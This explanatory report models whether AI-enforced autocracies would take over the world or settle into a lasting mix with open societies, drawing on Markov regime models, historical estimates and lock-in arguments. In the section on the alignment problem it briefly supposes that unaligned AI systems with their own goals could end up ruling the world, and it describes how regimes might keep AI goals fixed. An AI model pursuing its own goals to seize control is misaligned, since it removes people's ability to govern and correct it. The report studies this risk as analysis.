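# Would AI-enforced autocracies that can still collapse take over the world, or settle into a lasting mix with open societies?

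## The question and the two-rate model

Artificial intelligence may make autocracies harder to overthrow. A ruler who can hand surveillance, policing, administration and military force to machines depends less on human supporters, who can desert. If autocracies never fall and open societies sometimes do, every loss of an open society is permanent, and eventually all countries are autocratic. This is the ratchet argument. But if autocracies keep even a small chance of collapse, some countries return to open government while others leave it, and the simplest mathematical model of these transitions predicts a lasting mix of regimes.

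So far no modern dictatorship has come close to permanence. The Nazis ruled Germany for 12 years, and Soviet rule in Russia lasted 74. *Stable totalitarianism*, by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, attributes the end of past totalitarian regimes to some combination of outside force, internal resistance and change over time. Advanced AI could weaken all three causes by giving a regime a military lead, watching for dissent, and pursuing a dictator's goals after the dictator's death. 80,000 Hours still roughly estimates the chance of a totalitarian regime lasting for millennia at below 1 percent, partly because such a regime would first have to dominate much of the world. Under the ratchet argument, autocracy could take over the world without a conqueror if countries became autocracies one at a time, each for its own reasons, and none ever reverted.

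### Terms

In this report, an open society is a country whose people can replace their rulers through fair elections or comparable means. Any other country counts as an autocracy. An AI-enforced autocracy relies on AI for surveillance, policing, administration or military force, so it depends less on human supporters.

The model has two rates. The backsliding rate, b, is the chance per year that an open society becomes an autocracy. The collapse chance, c, is the chance per year that an autocracy falls and an open society replaces it. A fall that leads to another autocracy does not count, so the model excludes the Iranian revolution of 1979, which replaced a monarchy with clerical rule. The collapse chance is therefore lower than the chance that a given dictator or ruling party loses power.

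If a regime type has the same chance of ending every year, its mean lifetime is one divided by that chance. If autocracy has a 1 percent chance of collapsing each year, it lasts 100 years on average, counting successive autocracies in the same country as one spell.

### Building the model

Let A be the share of the world's countries that are autocracies, which leaves 1 − A as the open share. Over a year a fraction b of the open societies backslide, and this adds b(1 − A) to the autocratic share. Over the same year a fraction c of the autocracies give way to open societies, and this removes cA. So:

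change in A per year = b(1 − A) − cA

When autocracies are rare, few of them are left to collapse and many open societies can still backslide, so A rises. When autocracies are common, A falls. In between lies a point where the two flows are equal, b(1 − A) = cA, and solving for A gives the share at which the world settles:

A* = b / (b + c)

Each rate is one over the mean lifetime of the kind of government it ends, so the settled autocratic share equals the mean lifetime of autocracies divided by the sum of the two mean lifetimes. This is because each country alternates between autocratic and open spells. If its autocratic spells last on average a quarter as long as its open ones, it spends a fifth of its time as an autocracy, and at any moment about a fifth of such countries will be autocracies.

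This balance is called the stationary mix. Individual countries keep changing, but the shares hold steady because changes in one direction cancel changes in the other. The political scientists Mainwaring and Pérez-Liñán (2014), in *Long-Run Equilibrium for the Proportion of Competitive Regimes*, applied the same reasoning to flows among democracies, semi-democracies and authoritarian regimes. If no authoritarian regime ever becomes a semi-democracy, their formula for the democratic share reduces to c/(b + c), which is the two-state result stated for democracies instead of autocracies.

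The long-run mix depends only on the ratio of b to c. If AI made both open societies and autocracies ten times as durable, their shares would settle at the same levels but take ten times as long to get there.

How long that is follows from the same equation. A little rearranging turns b(1 − A) − cA into −(b + c)(A − A*). The gap between the present share and the settled share therefore shrinks each year by a fixed proportion of itself, and after t years it is

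A(t) − A* = (A(0) − A*) × e^(−(b + c)t)

The settling time, 1/(b + c), is the time the gap takes to shrink to about 37 percent of its initial size. About 14 percent of the gap is left after two settling times, and about 5 percent after three. Because the two rates add, the settling time is shorter than either mean lifetime.

The starting share, A(0), appears in the formula only inside the gap, which shrinks toward zero, so the stationary mix does not depend on where the world begins. *Markov Processes*, a textbook chapter on models of this family, gives an example in which a happy person has a 10 percent chance of being sad the next day, and a sad person has a 30 percent chance of being happy. If 50 out of 100 people start out happy, the daily count of happy people runs 50, 60, 66, 70, 72. If all 100 do, it runs 100, 90, 84, 80, 78. Both series converge on 75. A single event, even a large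 one such as a wave of revolutions, therefore has no lasting effect on the shares unless it also changes the rates. AI's long-run effect on the mix depends on how it changes b and c.

The same chapter warns against extrapolating trends. Between 1975 and 2010, the share of countries rated free by Freedom House, an American organisation that assesses political freedom, rose by about 20 percentage points. Extending that trend in a straight line would make nearly eight in nine countries free by 2080. The model, using rough estimates of how often countries moved between categories in each direction, instead levels off at 62.5 percent free, 25 percent partly free and 12.5 percent not free. Predicting the end point from several decades of democratic decline would be no more reliable.

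### A worked example

*Quantifying the 'end of history' through a Bayesian Markov-chain approach* (Klimm, 2022) uses political records from 1800 to 2018 to estimate a mean lifetime of 337 years for open societies and 84 years for autocracies. These lifetimes give a backsliding rate of 1/337, or about 0.3 percent a year, and a collapse chance of 1/84, or about 1.2 percent a year. The autocratic share then settles at 84/(84 + 337), or about 20 percent, with a settling time of about 67 years.

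The world is far from that balance. Nord, Altman and colleagues (2026) counted 92 autocracies and 87 democracies at the end of 2025 in *Democracy Report 2026*, an autocratic share of 51 percent. At the assumed rates, about one autocracy a year would at first become an open society, while about one open society every four years would become an autocracy, so the autocratic share would fall. The middle column below shows that path. The columns on either side start from a world with no autocracies and a world with only autocracies.

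| Years elapsed | Starting from 0% autocratic | Starting from 51% | Starting from 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10% | 35% | 58% |
| 100 | 15% | 27% | 38% |
| 200 | 19% | 22% | 24% |
| 400 | 20% | 20% | 20% |

At the balance point, about 36 of the 179 countries would be autocracies and 143 would be open. Countries would still change: about every two years and four months, one open country would become an autocracy and one autocracy would become open. This is not a forecast, since the rates come from two centuries in which no ruler had AI, but it does illustrate the reply to the ratchet argument. At these rates, even a world that began entirely autocratic would be mostly open within a century.

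### When autocracies never fall

If c is zero and everything else stays the same, the formula for the settled share becomes b/b, which is 1. The yearly change in A becomes b(1 − A), which stays positive until no open society remains. Autocracy is then an absorbing state, one that a country can enter but never leave, and total autocracy is an absorbing state for the world. Reaching it would also be lock-in, an event after which some important feature of the long-run future is far less uncertain than before.

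This result holds whatever the size of b, because very durable open societies only delay it. If open societies keep their mean lifetime of 337 years, half of today's 87 would be gone after about 230 years, and the last would fall, on average, after about 1,700 years. The textbook's conditions for a mix that keeps churning include being able to get from any state to any other, and that condition fails here.

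The outcome depends heavily on whether the collapse chance, c, is zero or merely small, and there are three views about what will happen. The first is that AI will reduce c to zero, or effectively zero, and the world will end in total autocracy. The second is that c will stay above zero, and open societies and autocracies will coexist in a lasting mix. The third is that autocracies can still fall, but the mix may be so lopsided, or so slow to change, that it amounts to total autocracy. For example, if autocracies lasted 10,000 years on average and open societies still lasted 337, the stationary mix would be 97 percent autocratic, with about six open societies among the 179 countries.

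### What the model assumes

The model treats b and c as constant over time and unaffected by how long a regime has lasted, so an autocracy in its eightieth year is as likely to collapse as one in its first. Klimm found some support for leaving out a regime's past. Among models that based a country's next step on anything from its latest recorded score to its latest seven, the one that used only the latest fitted the data best. Drift over time is harder to dismiss. Nord and colleagues counted 27 countries becoming more democratic and 12 becoming more autocratic in 2005, compared with 18 and 44 in 2025. Those counts include countries that moved without crossing the line between the two regime types, so they do not measure b and c, but a swing of that size is hard to reconcile with fixed rates. If the rates change, b/(b + c) gives only the point toward which the world is currently heading, and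 that point changes too.

The two-rate model also treats countries as independent, which they are not. Klimm, whose model shares the assumption, points to the decline of European democracies in the 1930s and the fall of the Soviet Union as times when many regimes changed together. Dependence doesn't change the average autocratic share, but it makes the swings around that average larger. With 179 independent countries and a stationary mix of 20 percent autocracies, chance typically moves the autocratic share by about 3 percentage points either way. Suppose instead that the world consists of ten equal blocs of countries whose regimes change together, so that the model counts each bloc as one unit. The typical swing is then about 13 points, and four or more blocs would be autocratic at once about an eighth of the time. All ten would be autocratic at once only about one ten-millionth of the time.

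The model also allows only two regime types, with nothing in between. *Democratic Transitions*, by Epstein, Bates and colleagues, separated partial from full democracies, and with three categories it recovered a link between income and democracy that earlier work with two categories had rejected. The number of categories also affects the long-run mix of regimes. Klimm scored regimes on a 21-step scale and obtained a long-run autocratic share of 28 percent, while the two-state formula, using lifetimes from the same data, gives 20 percent. One likely reason is that the 337-year lifetime applies to full democracies, and partial democracies return to autocracy sooner.

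Finally, the model gives every country the same two rates. The finding on income in Epstein and colleagues is evidence against this, since it implies that richer countries leave autocracy more readily and stay democratic longer. AI could make the differences much sharper, because some governments will be able to buy or build the means of enforcement and others will not. Suppose that a fifth of all countries could never escape autocracy once they entered it, while the rest kept the lifetimes of the worked example. Every country in that fifth would eventually become autocratic, the others would settle into their usual mix, and the world would stabilize at 36 percent autocratic. It would matter a good deal which countries were in that fifth, but the formula counts each country once, regardless of population. Autocracies were 51 percent of countries at the end of 2025, but 74 percent of the world's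 people lived in them, by the count of Nord and colleagues.

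## The case that all countries end up autocratic

The ratchet argument is a case of a wider claim about stable (or absorbing) states. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that a society with some fixed chance each year of entering a stable state will almost certainly enter one eventually. If the yearly chance is 0.1 percent, the probability that the society has not entered one is 37 percent after 1,000 years and less than 1 percent after 5,000.

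Karnofsky's post on the long-run effects of AI, *Weak point in "most important century"*, makes the same point about governments' intentions. A society that does not want to fix its institutions forever may change its mind in any later year, and it may then need only a few years to make them permanent. The longer the period, the more chances it has to change its mind.

The ratchet argument requires the yearly chance of entering a stable state to stay fixed, or at least not shrink too quickly. If that chance started at 0.1 percent and halved every century, the chance of ever entering a stable state would be only about 13 percent. The argument therefore assumes that open societies do not become steadily better at protecting themselves.

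Finnveden and colleagues discuss stable states in general, not just autocracy. Their examples of what an AI-run institution could preserve include democratic decision-making and a ban on certain weapons. They add that if bad stable states ever became permanently very unlikely, some minimal stabilization would probably have happened already. Their argument implies that some features of society will become permanent. The further claim that autocracy will be one of them rests on the ratchet argument's premise that open societies cannot make themselves permanent.

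That addition is open to question. An open society could use AI to protect fair elections and leave everything else to the voters. Finnveden and colleagues think it is plausibly good for an institution to be stable against everything except endorsed sources of change, such as voting. If today's 92 autocracies never fell, and each of the 87 open societies was as likely to become permanently open as autocratic, about half of the open societies would survive. In that case, 76 percent of countries would end up autocratic, instead of 100 percent.

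### How AI could bring the collapse chance close to zero

Finnveden and colleagues argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), if developed, could remove most of what has brought governments down. They define AGI as AI that can do all relevant tasks at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human.

One of these causes is succession. When a ruler dies, the next one may want something different. Finnveden and colleagues cite the economist Bryan Caplan, who considers succession by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. They also cite the researcher Anders Sandberg, whose analysis suggests that the average dictator would rule only about four years longer if nobody aged. Longer lives for rulers would therefore do little to prolong most dictatorships, though they might matter more for the few regimes that survive every other threat.

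AI systems would not age, and a regime could copy them. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025), the philosopher William MacAskill imagines that Stalin had uploaded his mind to a computer in the 1950s, or trained an AGI to imitate him closely. Copies could then have filled every position in the Politburo, the police and the army. MacAskill argues that such a regime could last indefinitely without outside interference.

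A second cause is that AI could replace the regime's human supporters. Hanson (2021), in *Will tech help totalitarians?*, explains that governments fall when people with a large enough share of local military power coordinate a rebellion. To prevent this, a totalitarian government can control schools and news media and plant spies in the population, and it must watch its own officials even more closely. If AI systems that shared the regime's goals did the work of soldiers and officials, the regime would have far fewer people to watch. Finnveden and colleagues conclude that coups by essential supporters would disappear because the regime would have none. They also consider it implausible that a revolt could succeed against the regime's united forces if the regime is powerful enough.

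They also estimated the cost of assigning one AI watcher to every person. In 2022, renting hardware with probably at least as much computing power as a human brain cost about $10 an hour, or about $88,000 a year for each person watched. Computing prices have historically fallen between sixfold and 300-fold per decade. Ten years of such declines would cut the annual cost to roughly $300 to $15,000 per person, although current chip designs are approaching physical limits. Finnveden and colleagues think a regime would need much less surveillance than this.

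The regime's goals must also survive as stored information. Computers can protect data by keeping several copies and, at each point, using the version that most of them share. If each of three copies has an independent 1 percent chance of an error at a given point, the majority will be wrong there about once in 3,400 cases. With nine copies, it will be wrong about once in 80 million. An earthquake could destroy every copy in one building, so the regime would also have to keep them far apart.

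Accurate storage does not keep an AI system's goals from changing as it learns. Finnveden and colleagues accept that this drift could happen, and they propose several checks:

- For important decisions, the regime could start up fresh copies of the original system, give them the evidence in different orders and compare their judgments.
- It could frequently reset the systems that do routine work to an earlier, well-tested state.
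- Copies that have learned less could supervise copies that have learned more, since they have had less exposure to anything that might change their goals.
- If a question kept producing disagreement, the regime could forbid further inquiry into it. In the extreme case it could halt philosophical and technological progress altogether.

MacAskill compares the use of fresh copies to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask what the US Constitution means.

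All of this depends on solving the alignment problem, which means building AI that reliably pursues the goals its developers intend. Finnveden and colleagues say the problem is unsolved, but they think a permanent regime would need to solve only a relatively easy version of it. The AI would not have to be smarter than humans, and a dominant regime could use slow and expensive methods to check it. If nobody solves the problem, they expect AI systems with their own goals to end up ruling the world. The two-rate model doesn't cover that outcome because it assumes that humans still govern countries.

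### How long such a regime could last

Finnveden and colleagues consider their arguments about storing goals and resisting attack solid, but they are less sure that AI systems would keep pursuing those goals. They know of no credible objection to total stability, but cannot show they have ruled out every source of drift.

Finnveden and colleagues are especially confident that a civilization could remain stable on Earth for millions of years, because it could do so by stagnating completely. A civilization that lasted billions or trillions of years would have to leave Earth before the sun destroyed it, and it might encounter aliens or unforeseen physical events. Leaving aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could be stable for a trillion years. They say the arguments fairly robustly support a probability of at least 20 percent.

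These estimates imply a very low chance of collapse. If an autocracy had a 90 percent chance of lasting a million years, its yearly chance of collapse would be about one in 10 million, more than 100,000 times lower than the 1 in 84 of the worked example. But Finnveden and colleagues estimate what is feasible, not what is likely, and their figures do not cover how many autocrats would obtain the technology or use it well.

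### The need for dominance

Finnveden and colleagues' claim about millions of years also assumes an institution with uncontested military and economic dominance, such as one that a large majority of the world's powers had agreed to create and arm. An autocracy in a single country does not have that dominance.

The obvious danger for such a country is invasion. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" ended because Germany lost a war, and the Aztec empire lasted about a century before the Spanish and their local allies conquered it. But dominance also helps a regime stay stable internally. An institution that dominated the world could rely on slow, thoroughly tested AI because it could ban anything better. A single country cannot stop its rivals from building better AI, so it may have to adopt new systems before fully testing them.

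Halting progress to prevent drift is similarly risky for one country among many. Japan almost completely suppressed the use of guns during a long period of isolation, but its government adopted them again after an American fleet arrived in 1853. An autocracy that froze its technology today would face the same problem, probably much sooner.

MacAskill's condition is weaker. He argues that a country could lock itself in indefinitely if it eventually became the world's single dominant power or could stably keep a share of world power. These two possibilities affect the ratchet argument differently.

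MacAskill considers a hegemon reasonably likely in the decades after AGI, because a small lead in AI could grow into a decisive one. In that case the outcome would depend mainly on which country took the lead, and much less on the gradual loss of open societies. The hegemon could be an open society. MacAskill suggests that if the United States won the race and built its liberal ideas into AI-enforced institutions, its founders' influence could last an extremely long time.

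The ratchet argument fits better with a world in which many countries keep their share of power. MacAskill thinks this could happen if defending territory became much easier than attacking it. Castles and trench warfare gave defenders only a temporary advantage, but he argues that advanced technology could make the advantage permanent. Countries might also make binding treaties by building their military AI systems to obey the terms. Either arrangement would protect autocracies from foreign intervention and open societies from conquest, so open societies would become autocracies only through internal causes such as coups or elected leaders who dismantle elections.

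An autocracy could secure all of this in stages, using a few decades of stability to prepare for the next few.

### The timetable if autocracies never fall

If c is zero everywhere and open societies last 337 years on average, even a world that starts with all 195 countries open would be 99 percent autocratic after about 1,550 years. The last open society would fall after about 1,970 years on average.

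The second figure comes from adding up the waits between one fall and the next. With 195 open societies, the average wait for the first fall is 337/195 years, or about 21 months. The next wait is 337/194 years, and so on, until the last open society remains alone for an average of 337 years. The total is:

337 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/195) ≈ 1,970 years

The sum in brackets is about 5.85. It grows slowly as countries are added, so doubling their number to 390 would delay the end date by only about 230 years. Chance would typically move that date by more, about 430 years in either direction.

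Changing the mean lifetime of open societies changes every date in proportion:

| Mean lifetime of an open society | Half of countries autocratic | 99% autocratic | Last open society falls, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34 years | 24 years | 157 years | 199 years |
| 100 years | 69 years | 461 years | 585 years |
| 337 years | 234 years | 1,550 years | 1,970 years |
| 3,370 years | 2,340 years | 15,500 years | 19,700 years |

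Starting from today's mix of open and autocratic countries, rather than an entirely open world, makes little difference. If open societies last 337 years on average, the world would reach 99 percent autocracy after about 1,310 years instead of 1,550.

AI could shorten the timetable by speeding up political change. Finnveden and colleagues argue that wars and major shifts of power result largely from social processes and technological progress, and that AGI would accelerate both. If this made open societies fall ten times as often, the last one would fall after about two centuries (first row of the table).

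The timetable in the third row assumes that autocracies have no chance of collapse from the start, and that none gives way to an open society for almost 2,000 years. Neither has been true of autocracies so far, so the timetable would begin only once AI had made them permanent.

### Estimates of the risk

80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* gives a rough estimate of a related risk over the next century or so. It assigns a 25 percent chance to technology making permanent rule possible, a 25 percent chance to a leader or group then trying to achieve it, and a 5 percent chance to the attempt succeeding, for a combined chance of about 0.3 percent.

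The original estimate was about 1 in 30,000, roughly a hundred times lower. It was the product of a 10 percent chance that someone develops AI that gives its owner a decisive advantage, a 3 percent chance that a totalitarian state controls it, and a 1 percent chance that the state entrenches itself forever. 80,000 Hours later updated the article in response to feedback.

There are reasons to think the first figure was much too low, and some of them also apply to the revised figure. 80,000 Hours puts the chance of success at only 5 percent partly because it expects other countries to resist. But autocracies often help one another, as Nazi Germany, fascist Italy and imperial Japan did. Several autocracies could also keep control of their own territory permanently without any of them ruling the world.

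This second possibility, which 80,000 Hours calls "One country is lost," is the one that matters for the ratchet argument. A totalitarian government in a large country uses AI and surveillance to entrench its rule at home. It can buy, copy or steal the technology rather than invent it. 80,000 Hours suggests that entrenchment in one of the most powerful countries may be the most likely way for totalitarianism to shape the long-term future.

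However, the calculation counts an attempt as successful only if the regime gains a decisive advantage over its rivals, which is much harder than holding on to one country. The result depends strongly on this definition. If success meant only holding on to one country, and the chance of that were, for illustration, 50 percent instead of 5, the same calculation would give about 3 percent.

Caplan has estimated a 5 percent chance that a single totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand. His estimate depends heavily on how many independent countries remain.

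### Hanson's doubts and Karnofsky's reply

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that AI would make anyone's control permanent. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), his review of MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, he argues that immortality does not produce stable values. Firms, cities and nations can outlive all their members, yet their values often change. Software does not age as people do, but it "consistently rots." Hanson also sees many good reasons to doubt that an AGI's values would stay separate from the rest of its thinking, and so survive as it learns, as some people expect.

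Software rot is a serious problem for Finnveden and colleagues' argument. Programs usually deteriorate because the systems and needs around them change, and error correction does not prevent this because it only keeps the copies intact. Frequent resets and supervision may help. A regime could also prevent its surroundings from changing, but only if it dominated them.

But a regime can change its values a great deal and still be an autocracy. If a communist dictatorship became nationalist, or an AI system gradually reinterpreted a dead ruler's instructions, the country would still count as autocratic in the two-rate model. Such drift raises the chance of collapse only if it sometimes leads to fair elections or something comparable. The ratchet argument therefore requires less stability than the lock-in of particular values that Hanson criticizes.

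Hanson also doubts that one power would take over the world. He thinks only one scenario in MacAskill's book could lead to this, in which a single AI quickly becomes far more capable than all of humanity, and he considers it unlikely. He adds that even a power that dominated Earth would face competition from aliens in roughly a billion years. Neither point weakens the ratchet argument much, because the ratchet does not require a single conqueror and, at the rates in the table, would finish within 20,000 years.

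In an earlier critique of Karnofsky's writing on lock-in, Hanson emphasized competition between societies. A government with complete control at home could still lose a war. In his reply, Karnofsky agreed that technology seems less likely to remove this source of change than to remove ageing, generational turnover or natural disasters. But he gave three reasons why military competition might end anyway:

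- The first country to develop AI that automates scientific research could gain the equivalent of several centuries of progress over its rivals in a few months, and power could then become concentrated in its hands.
- The major powers might foresee this danger and agree to divide up space, with commitments not to attack one another.
- Settlements in space might be easier to defend than to attack.

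Karnofsky said he was far from confident in this reasoning, which shows how competition could end but does not establish that it will.

Competition might also continue without helping open societies. Karnofsky describes a future in which military rivalry favours the most productive and aggressive societies until they occupy most of the galaxy. Governments could keep falling to their rivals, but if the winners were also autocracies, the collapse chance would still be zero. For competition to prevent all countries from ending up autocratic, open societies would have to win some of the time, or defeated autocracies would have to become open.

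## The case for a lasting mix

The reply to the ratchet argument is that an autocracy can last a very long time without lasting forever. If the chance of collapse, c, stays constant and above zero, every autocracy eventually falls, and the autocratic share of countries settles below 100 percent. For example, if AI made autocracies last 1,000 years on average, about twelve times the historical estimate of 84, while open societies still lasted 337, about a quarter of all countries would be open at the balance point.

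Autocracies fall for many reasons, and a ruler would have to eliminate all of them to bring c to zero. Suppose ten independent causes each turned one autocracy in 1,000 into an open society every year. The total chance of collapse would be about 1 percent a year. A regime that used AI to remove nine of the causes would still face a 0.1 percent chance each year, which corresponds to the 1,000-year lifetime in the example.

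Accidents and misjudgments may be the hardest causes of democratization to remove. Rulers who try to prevent it sometimes speed it up by mistake. *Inexorable Force or Dying Wave?* (Randahl, 2025) describes how Portugal became a democracy after 1974. A military coup removed the ruling junta, and the new military government began reforms that quickly led to democracy, although prolonged military rule was also possible. A similar opening in Egypt did not last. The army removed Hosni Mubarak during mass protests in 2011, handed power to an elected government and later overthrew it.

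The argument's weak point is that it uses past autocracies to predict future ones. All past autocracies relied on human soldiers and officials, so AI may make their record a poor guide. A record of many falls also shows only that the average chance of collapse was above zero, not that every autocracy had some chance of collapsing.

### More than two regime types

The argument also works with more than two kinds of regime. Mainwaring and Pérez-Liñán's formula adds semi-democracies. Each year an authoritarian regime has a chance p_D of becoming a democracy and a chance p_S of becoming a semi-democracy. Democracies and semi-democracies break down into authoritarian rule with yearly chances b_D and b_S.

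At the balance point, as many democracies break down as authoritarian regimes become democracies, so there are p_D/b_D democracies for every authoritarian regime. By the same reasoning there are p_S/b_S semi-democracies for every authoritarian regime. Since the three shares add up to 1, the authoritarian share is:

A* = 1 / (1 + p_D/b_D + p_S/b_S)

Suppose authoritarian regimes have a 0.6 percent chance each year of becoming democracies and the same chance of becoming semi-democracies. Suppose also that 0.3 percent of democracies and 2 percent of semi-democracies become authoritarian each year. In the long run, there are then 2 democracies and 0.3 semi-democracies for every authoritarian regime, so the world settles at 30 percent authoritarian, 61 percent democratic and 9 percent semi-democratic. The authoritarian share reaches 100 percent only if authoritarian regimes have no chance of becoming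 either democracies or semi-democracies.

Mainwaring and Pérez-Liñán were interested only in moves into and out of authoritarian rule, so they assumed that countries never move between democracy and semi-democracy. Much of the recent decline of democracy has consisted of such moves, so a fuller model has to include them.

### An estimate from two centuries of records

Klimm built a model with 21 regime types from the Polity2 score, which rates each country every year from −10 (full autocracy) to +10 (full democracy). The score depends on how a country chooses its chief executive, what constrains that person's power and how competitive political participation is. The data cover 195 countries between 1800 and 2018, with an average of about 89 years of scores per country.

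The model uses 441 yearly probabilities, one for each possible move among its 21 scores, including staying at the same score. Many of these moves are rare and some have never happened, so Klimm used a Bayesian estimate, which combines an initial assumption with the recorded moves. The initial assumption is equivalent to one imaginary year at each score, split evenly among the 21 scores that could follow.

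In the resulting estimates, countries at either end of the scale rarely move. A country at −10 has a 97.5 percent chance of still being there a year later, compared with 78 percent for a country at 0. Most moves are small. A country at −9 has a 1.9 percent chance of rising to −8 within a year, but only a 0.2 percent chance of jumping to +10. Partial democracies can fall a long way in a single year. A country at +2 has a 1.4 percent yearly chance of dropping to −9, as Guatemala did in 1898 when Manuel Estrada Cabrera established a dictatorship.

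If countries keep moving between regime types at these rates, the world settles at 46 percent full democracies, 26 percent partial democracies and 28 percent autocracies. Only 2 percent of countries would be full autocracies. Klimm also reran the estimate with altered histories, in which the Soviet Union never collapsed and the Arab Spring brought more democracy, and the long-run mix barely changed.

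The model predicts that the autocratic share will rise from 2018 until it peaks at 34 percent in 2063, then fall, and that full democracies will not outnumber autocracies until 2070. The share rises at first because many countries were partial democracies in 2018, and in the short term these are more likely to become autocracies than full democracies. The two-rate model cannot produce this rise and fall, because its autocratic share always moves directly toward the settled level. Autocracy can therefore spread for several decades even if autocracies are a minority in the long-run mix.

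Both models approach that mix slowly. The shares in Klimm's 21-step model take about 400 years to come within 1 percent of their final values. The two-rate model, starting from today's autocratic share, would come within one percentage point in about 230 years. Klimm's model probably takes longer because most countries reach full democracy in several small moves, with reversals along the way.

The lifetimes of 337 and 84 years are averages, and individual regimes vary widely. When Klimm simulated 100,000 regimes of each type, half of the full democracies became autocracies within 244 years, and half of the full autocracies became democracies within 69. One full democracy in 100 lasted more than 1,450 years, and one full autocracy in 100 lasted more than 287. The data span only 219 years, so lifetimes longer than that are extrapolated from yearly moves, not observed.

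### Why the full model has more autocracies

The two-rate formula gives 20 percent autocracies instead of 28 because Klimm measured each lifetime from an extreme of the scale. A country at +10 takes an average of 337 years to become an autocracy, and a country at −10 takes an average of 84 years to become a democracy.

Most countries that leave autocracy become partial democracies, and many fall back without ever reaching +10, the top of the scale. The average open spell is therefore much shorter than 337 years. Similarly, most new autocracies start above −10, so the average autocratic spell is shorter than 84 years, though the correction is smaller.

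The long-run mix shows how much difference this makes. If 28 percent of countries are autocracies, open spells must last about 2.6 times as long as autocratic ones (72/28), but 337 years is four times 84. If autocratic spells averaged 84 years, open spells would average 216, and the backsliding rate would be about 0.46 percent a year instead of 0.3 percent.

Other data support the idea that partial democracies are fragile. *Unraveling 20th-century political regime dynamics using the physics of diffusion* (Pirker-Díaz, Wilson and colleagues, 2024) analysed how countries' political regimes changed between 1900 and 2021, using methods that physicists apply to drifting particles. Regimes between democracy and autocracy were less stable than either.

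### Limits of the estimate

Klimm's result is not evidence against permanent autocracy, because the method rules it out from the start. The imaginary year at each score gives every possible move a positive probability, including moves that have never happened. The model therefore always has a single long-run mix and cannot represent a regime that never falls.

Suppose a new kind of autocracy stayed at a score of −10 for a combined 1,000 years across several countries, without an exit. Klimm's formula would put its yearly chance of leaving that score at (20/21)/1,001, or about 1 in 1,050. Even if the regime were permanent, it would appear to stay at −10 for about 1,050 years on average. The estimate would grow with more data but never become infinite.

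The initial assumption makes little difference to the results from the historical data. When Klimm repeated the calculation using only recorded moves, the share of full democracies rose by about 2.5 percentage points and the overall pattern stayed the same. If the records had contained a group of autocratic scores that countries entered and never left, every country in the model would have ended up there. So autocracy was not an absorbing state between 1800 and 2018, but AI could still make it one.

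The choice of period is a more serious problem. Klimm thinks the last two centuries, when incomes rose rapidly, probably make moves toward democracy look more likely than a longer record would. Estimates based on the years before the Second World War give more autocracies than estimates based on the years after the Cold War. Full democracy is still the most common score in both, and in an estimate based on the Cold War years. But all three periods fall within the same two centuries, so none shows what the rates would be in an age less favorable to democracy.

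The mix also differs widely by region. When Klimm estimated the model separately for each continent, Europe, the Americas and Oceania had the most full democracies in the long run, while Asia and Africa had the most autocracies. Estimates for single countries varied even more. Most of the time, Switzerland and New Zealand would be democratic, and China, Iran and Oman would be autocratic. These estimates are rough because a single country has few changes of regime, but they suggest that the worldwide figure of a 1.2 percent chance of collapse per year is too high for some autocracies, including China.

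### Waves and contagion

Klimm's model treats each country as independent, but regime changes often spread from one country to another. Protests in Tunisia set off the Arab Spring uprisings in Egypt and Libya, and Georgia's change of government in 2003 preceded similar ones in other former Soviet republics. Randahl built a simulation that includes this spread to test whether the historical waves of democratization and reversal could occur without any change in the underlying process.

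The simulation uses the Electoral Democracy Index, which runs from 0 to 1 and comes from V-Dem, a research project that measures democracy worldwide. For each country and month, the model randomly determines whether a regime change occurs, then whether the country's score rises, falls or stays the same, and then by how much. The results affect the chances for the following month. Regime changes elsewhere in the region or the world make further changes more or less likely, depending on the type of change, and lose half their influence after four years. The model also includes consolidation, which means that a new regime is more likely to change again than a long-established one. It leaves out economic growth, technology and other outside trends.

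Randahl used the model to run 1,000 simulations of the period from 1791 to 2023. The median run produced five waves of democratization and five of autocratization. The real record has three and four, respectively, which is well within the range of the simulations. Waves can therefore arise from chance and contagion even when the underlying process is stable. A few decades in which many democracies fall do not show that AI, or anything else, has permanently changed the rates.

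The simulation fits the current decline in democracy less well. About 31 percent of runs had a wave of autocratization after 2000, but only 1.4 percent had one as deep as the actual decline. Randahl considers a decline this deep rare but plausible. But the same mismatch would be expected if the process had recently changed, so the simulation only weakly supports the view that it has not.

Randahl then ran the model another 1,000 times from the end of 2023 to 2100. In the median run democracy reached its lowest point in 2024, but in a quarter of runs the low came in 2034 or later, and in a tenth it came in 2062 or later. Two-thirds of runs passed the 2010 peak at some point, at a median date of 2042. By 2100 world democracy was above its 2023 level in 62 percent of runs and above its 2010 level in 45 percent.

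Randahl's introduction gives different figures, with a median date of 2055 and only 45 percent of runs ending above the 2023 level. The detailed results are more credible because they match the abstract's date of 2042 and because the median run ends just below the 2010 peak, as one would expect if slightly fewer than half of the runs finished above it.

In half of the runs, the level in 2100 is within the range the world experienced between the mid-1990s and the early 2010s. The projections therefore show neither a steady advance of democracy nor a slide into total autocracy. But 76 years is a short time for a ratchet to take effect. With c at zero and open societies lasting 337 years on average, about 80 percent of today's open societies would still be open in 2100.

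Without limits, contagion in Randahl's simulations could feed on itself, with each fall making the next more likely, until the whole world was democratic or autocratic. Randahl saw no historical support for such an outcome, and so capped the measures of recent change at roughly their highest historical values. The caps affected only a small fraction of runs, but those runs matter most to the ratchet argument. This restriction is sensible for a model of the past, but it means the simulations cannot show whether total autocracy is possible.

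Contagion between countries could also change the mix the world settles into. *Regime Survival and Fall* (2014), a chapter of the book that contains the three-regime formula, found that Latin American dictatorships were more likely to give way after neighboring countries had made the transition, and that competitive regimes were less likely to break down when more of the region was democratic. If this holds generally, b falls and c rises as open societies become more common, and the reverse happens as they become rarer.

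The starting point may then matter, unlike in the two-rate model. Suppose b is 0.3 percent and c is 1.2 percent while most countries are open, but the two rates swap once most countries are autocracies. A world that starts mostly open will settle at 20 percent autocratic, and one that starts mostly autocratic will settle at 80 percent. Both outcomes are lasting mixes, but a large shock could move the world from one to the other.

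### Where the world stands now

Nord and colleagues divide 179 countries into four types. Liberal democracies have free elections, strong checks on the executive and equal protection of civil liberties. Electoral democracies have free elections but weaker protections. Electoral autocracies hold elections that are not free and fair, and closed autocracies hold no meaningful elections for the top office.

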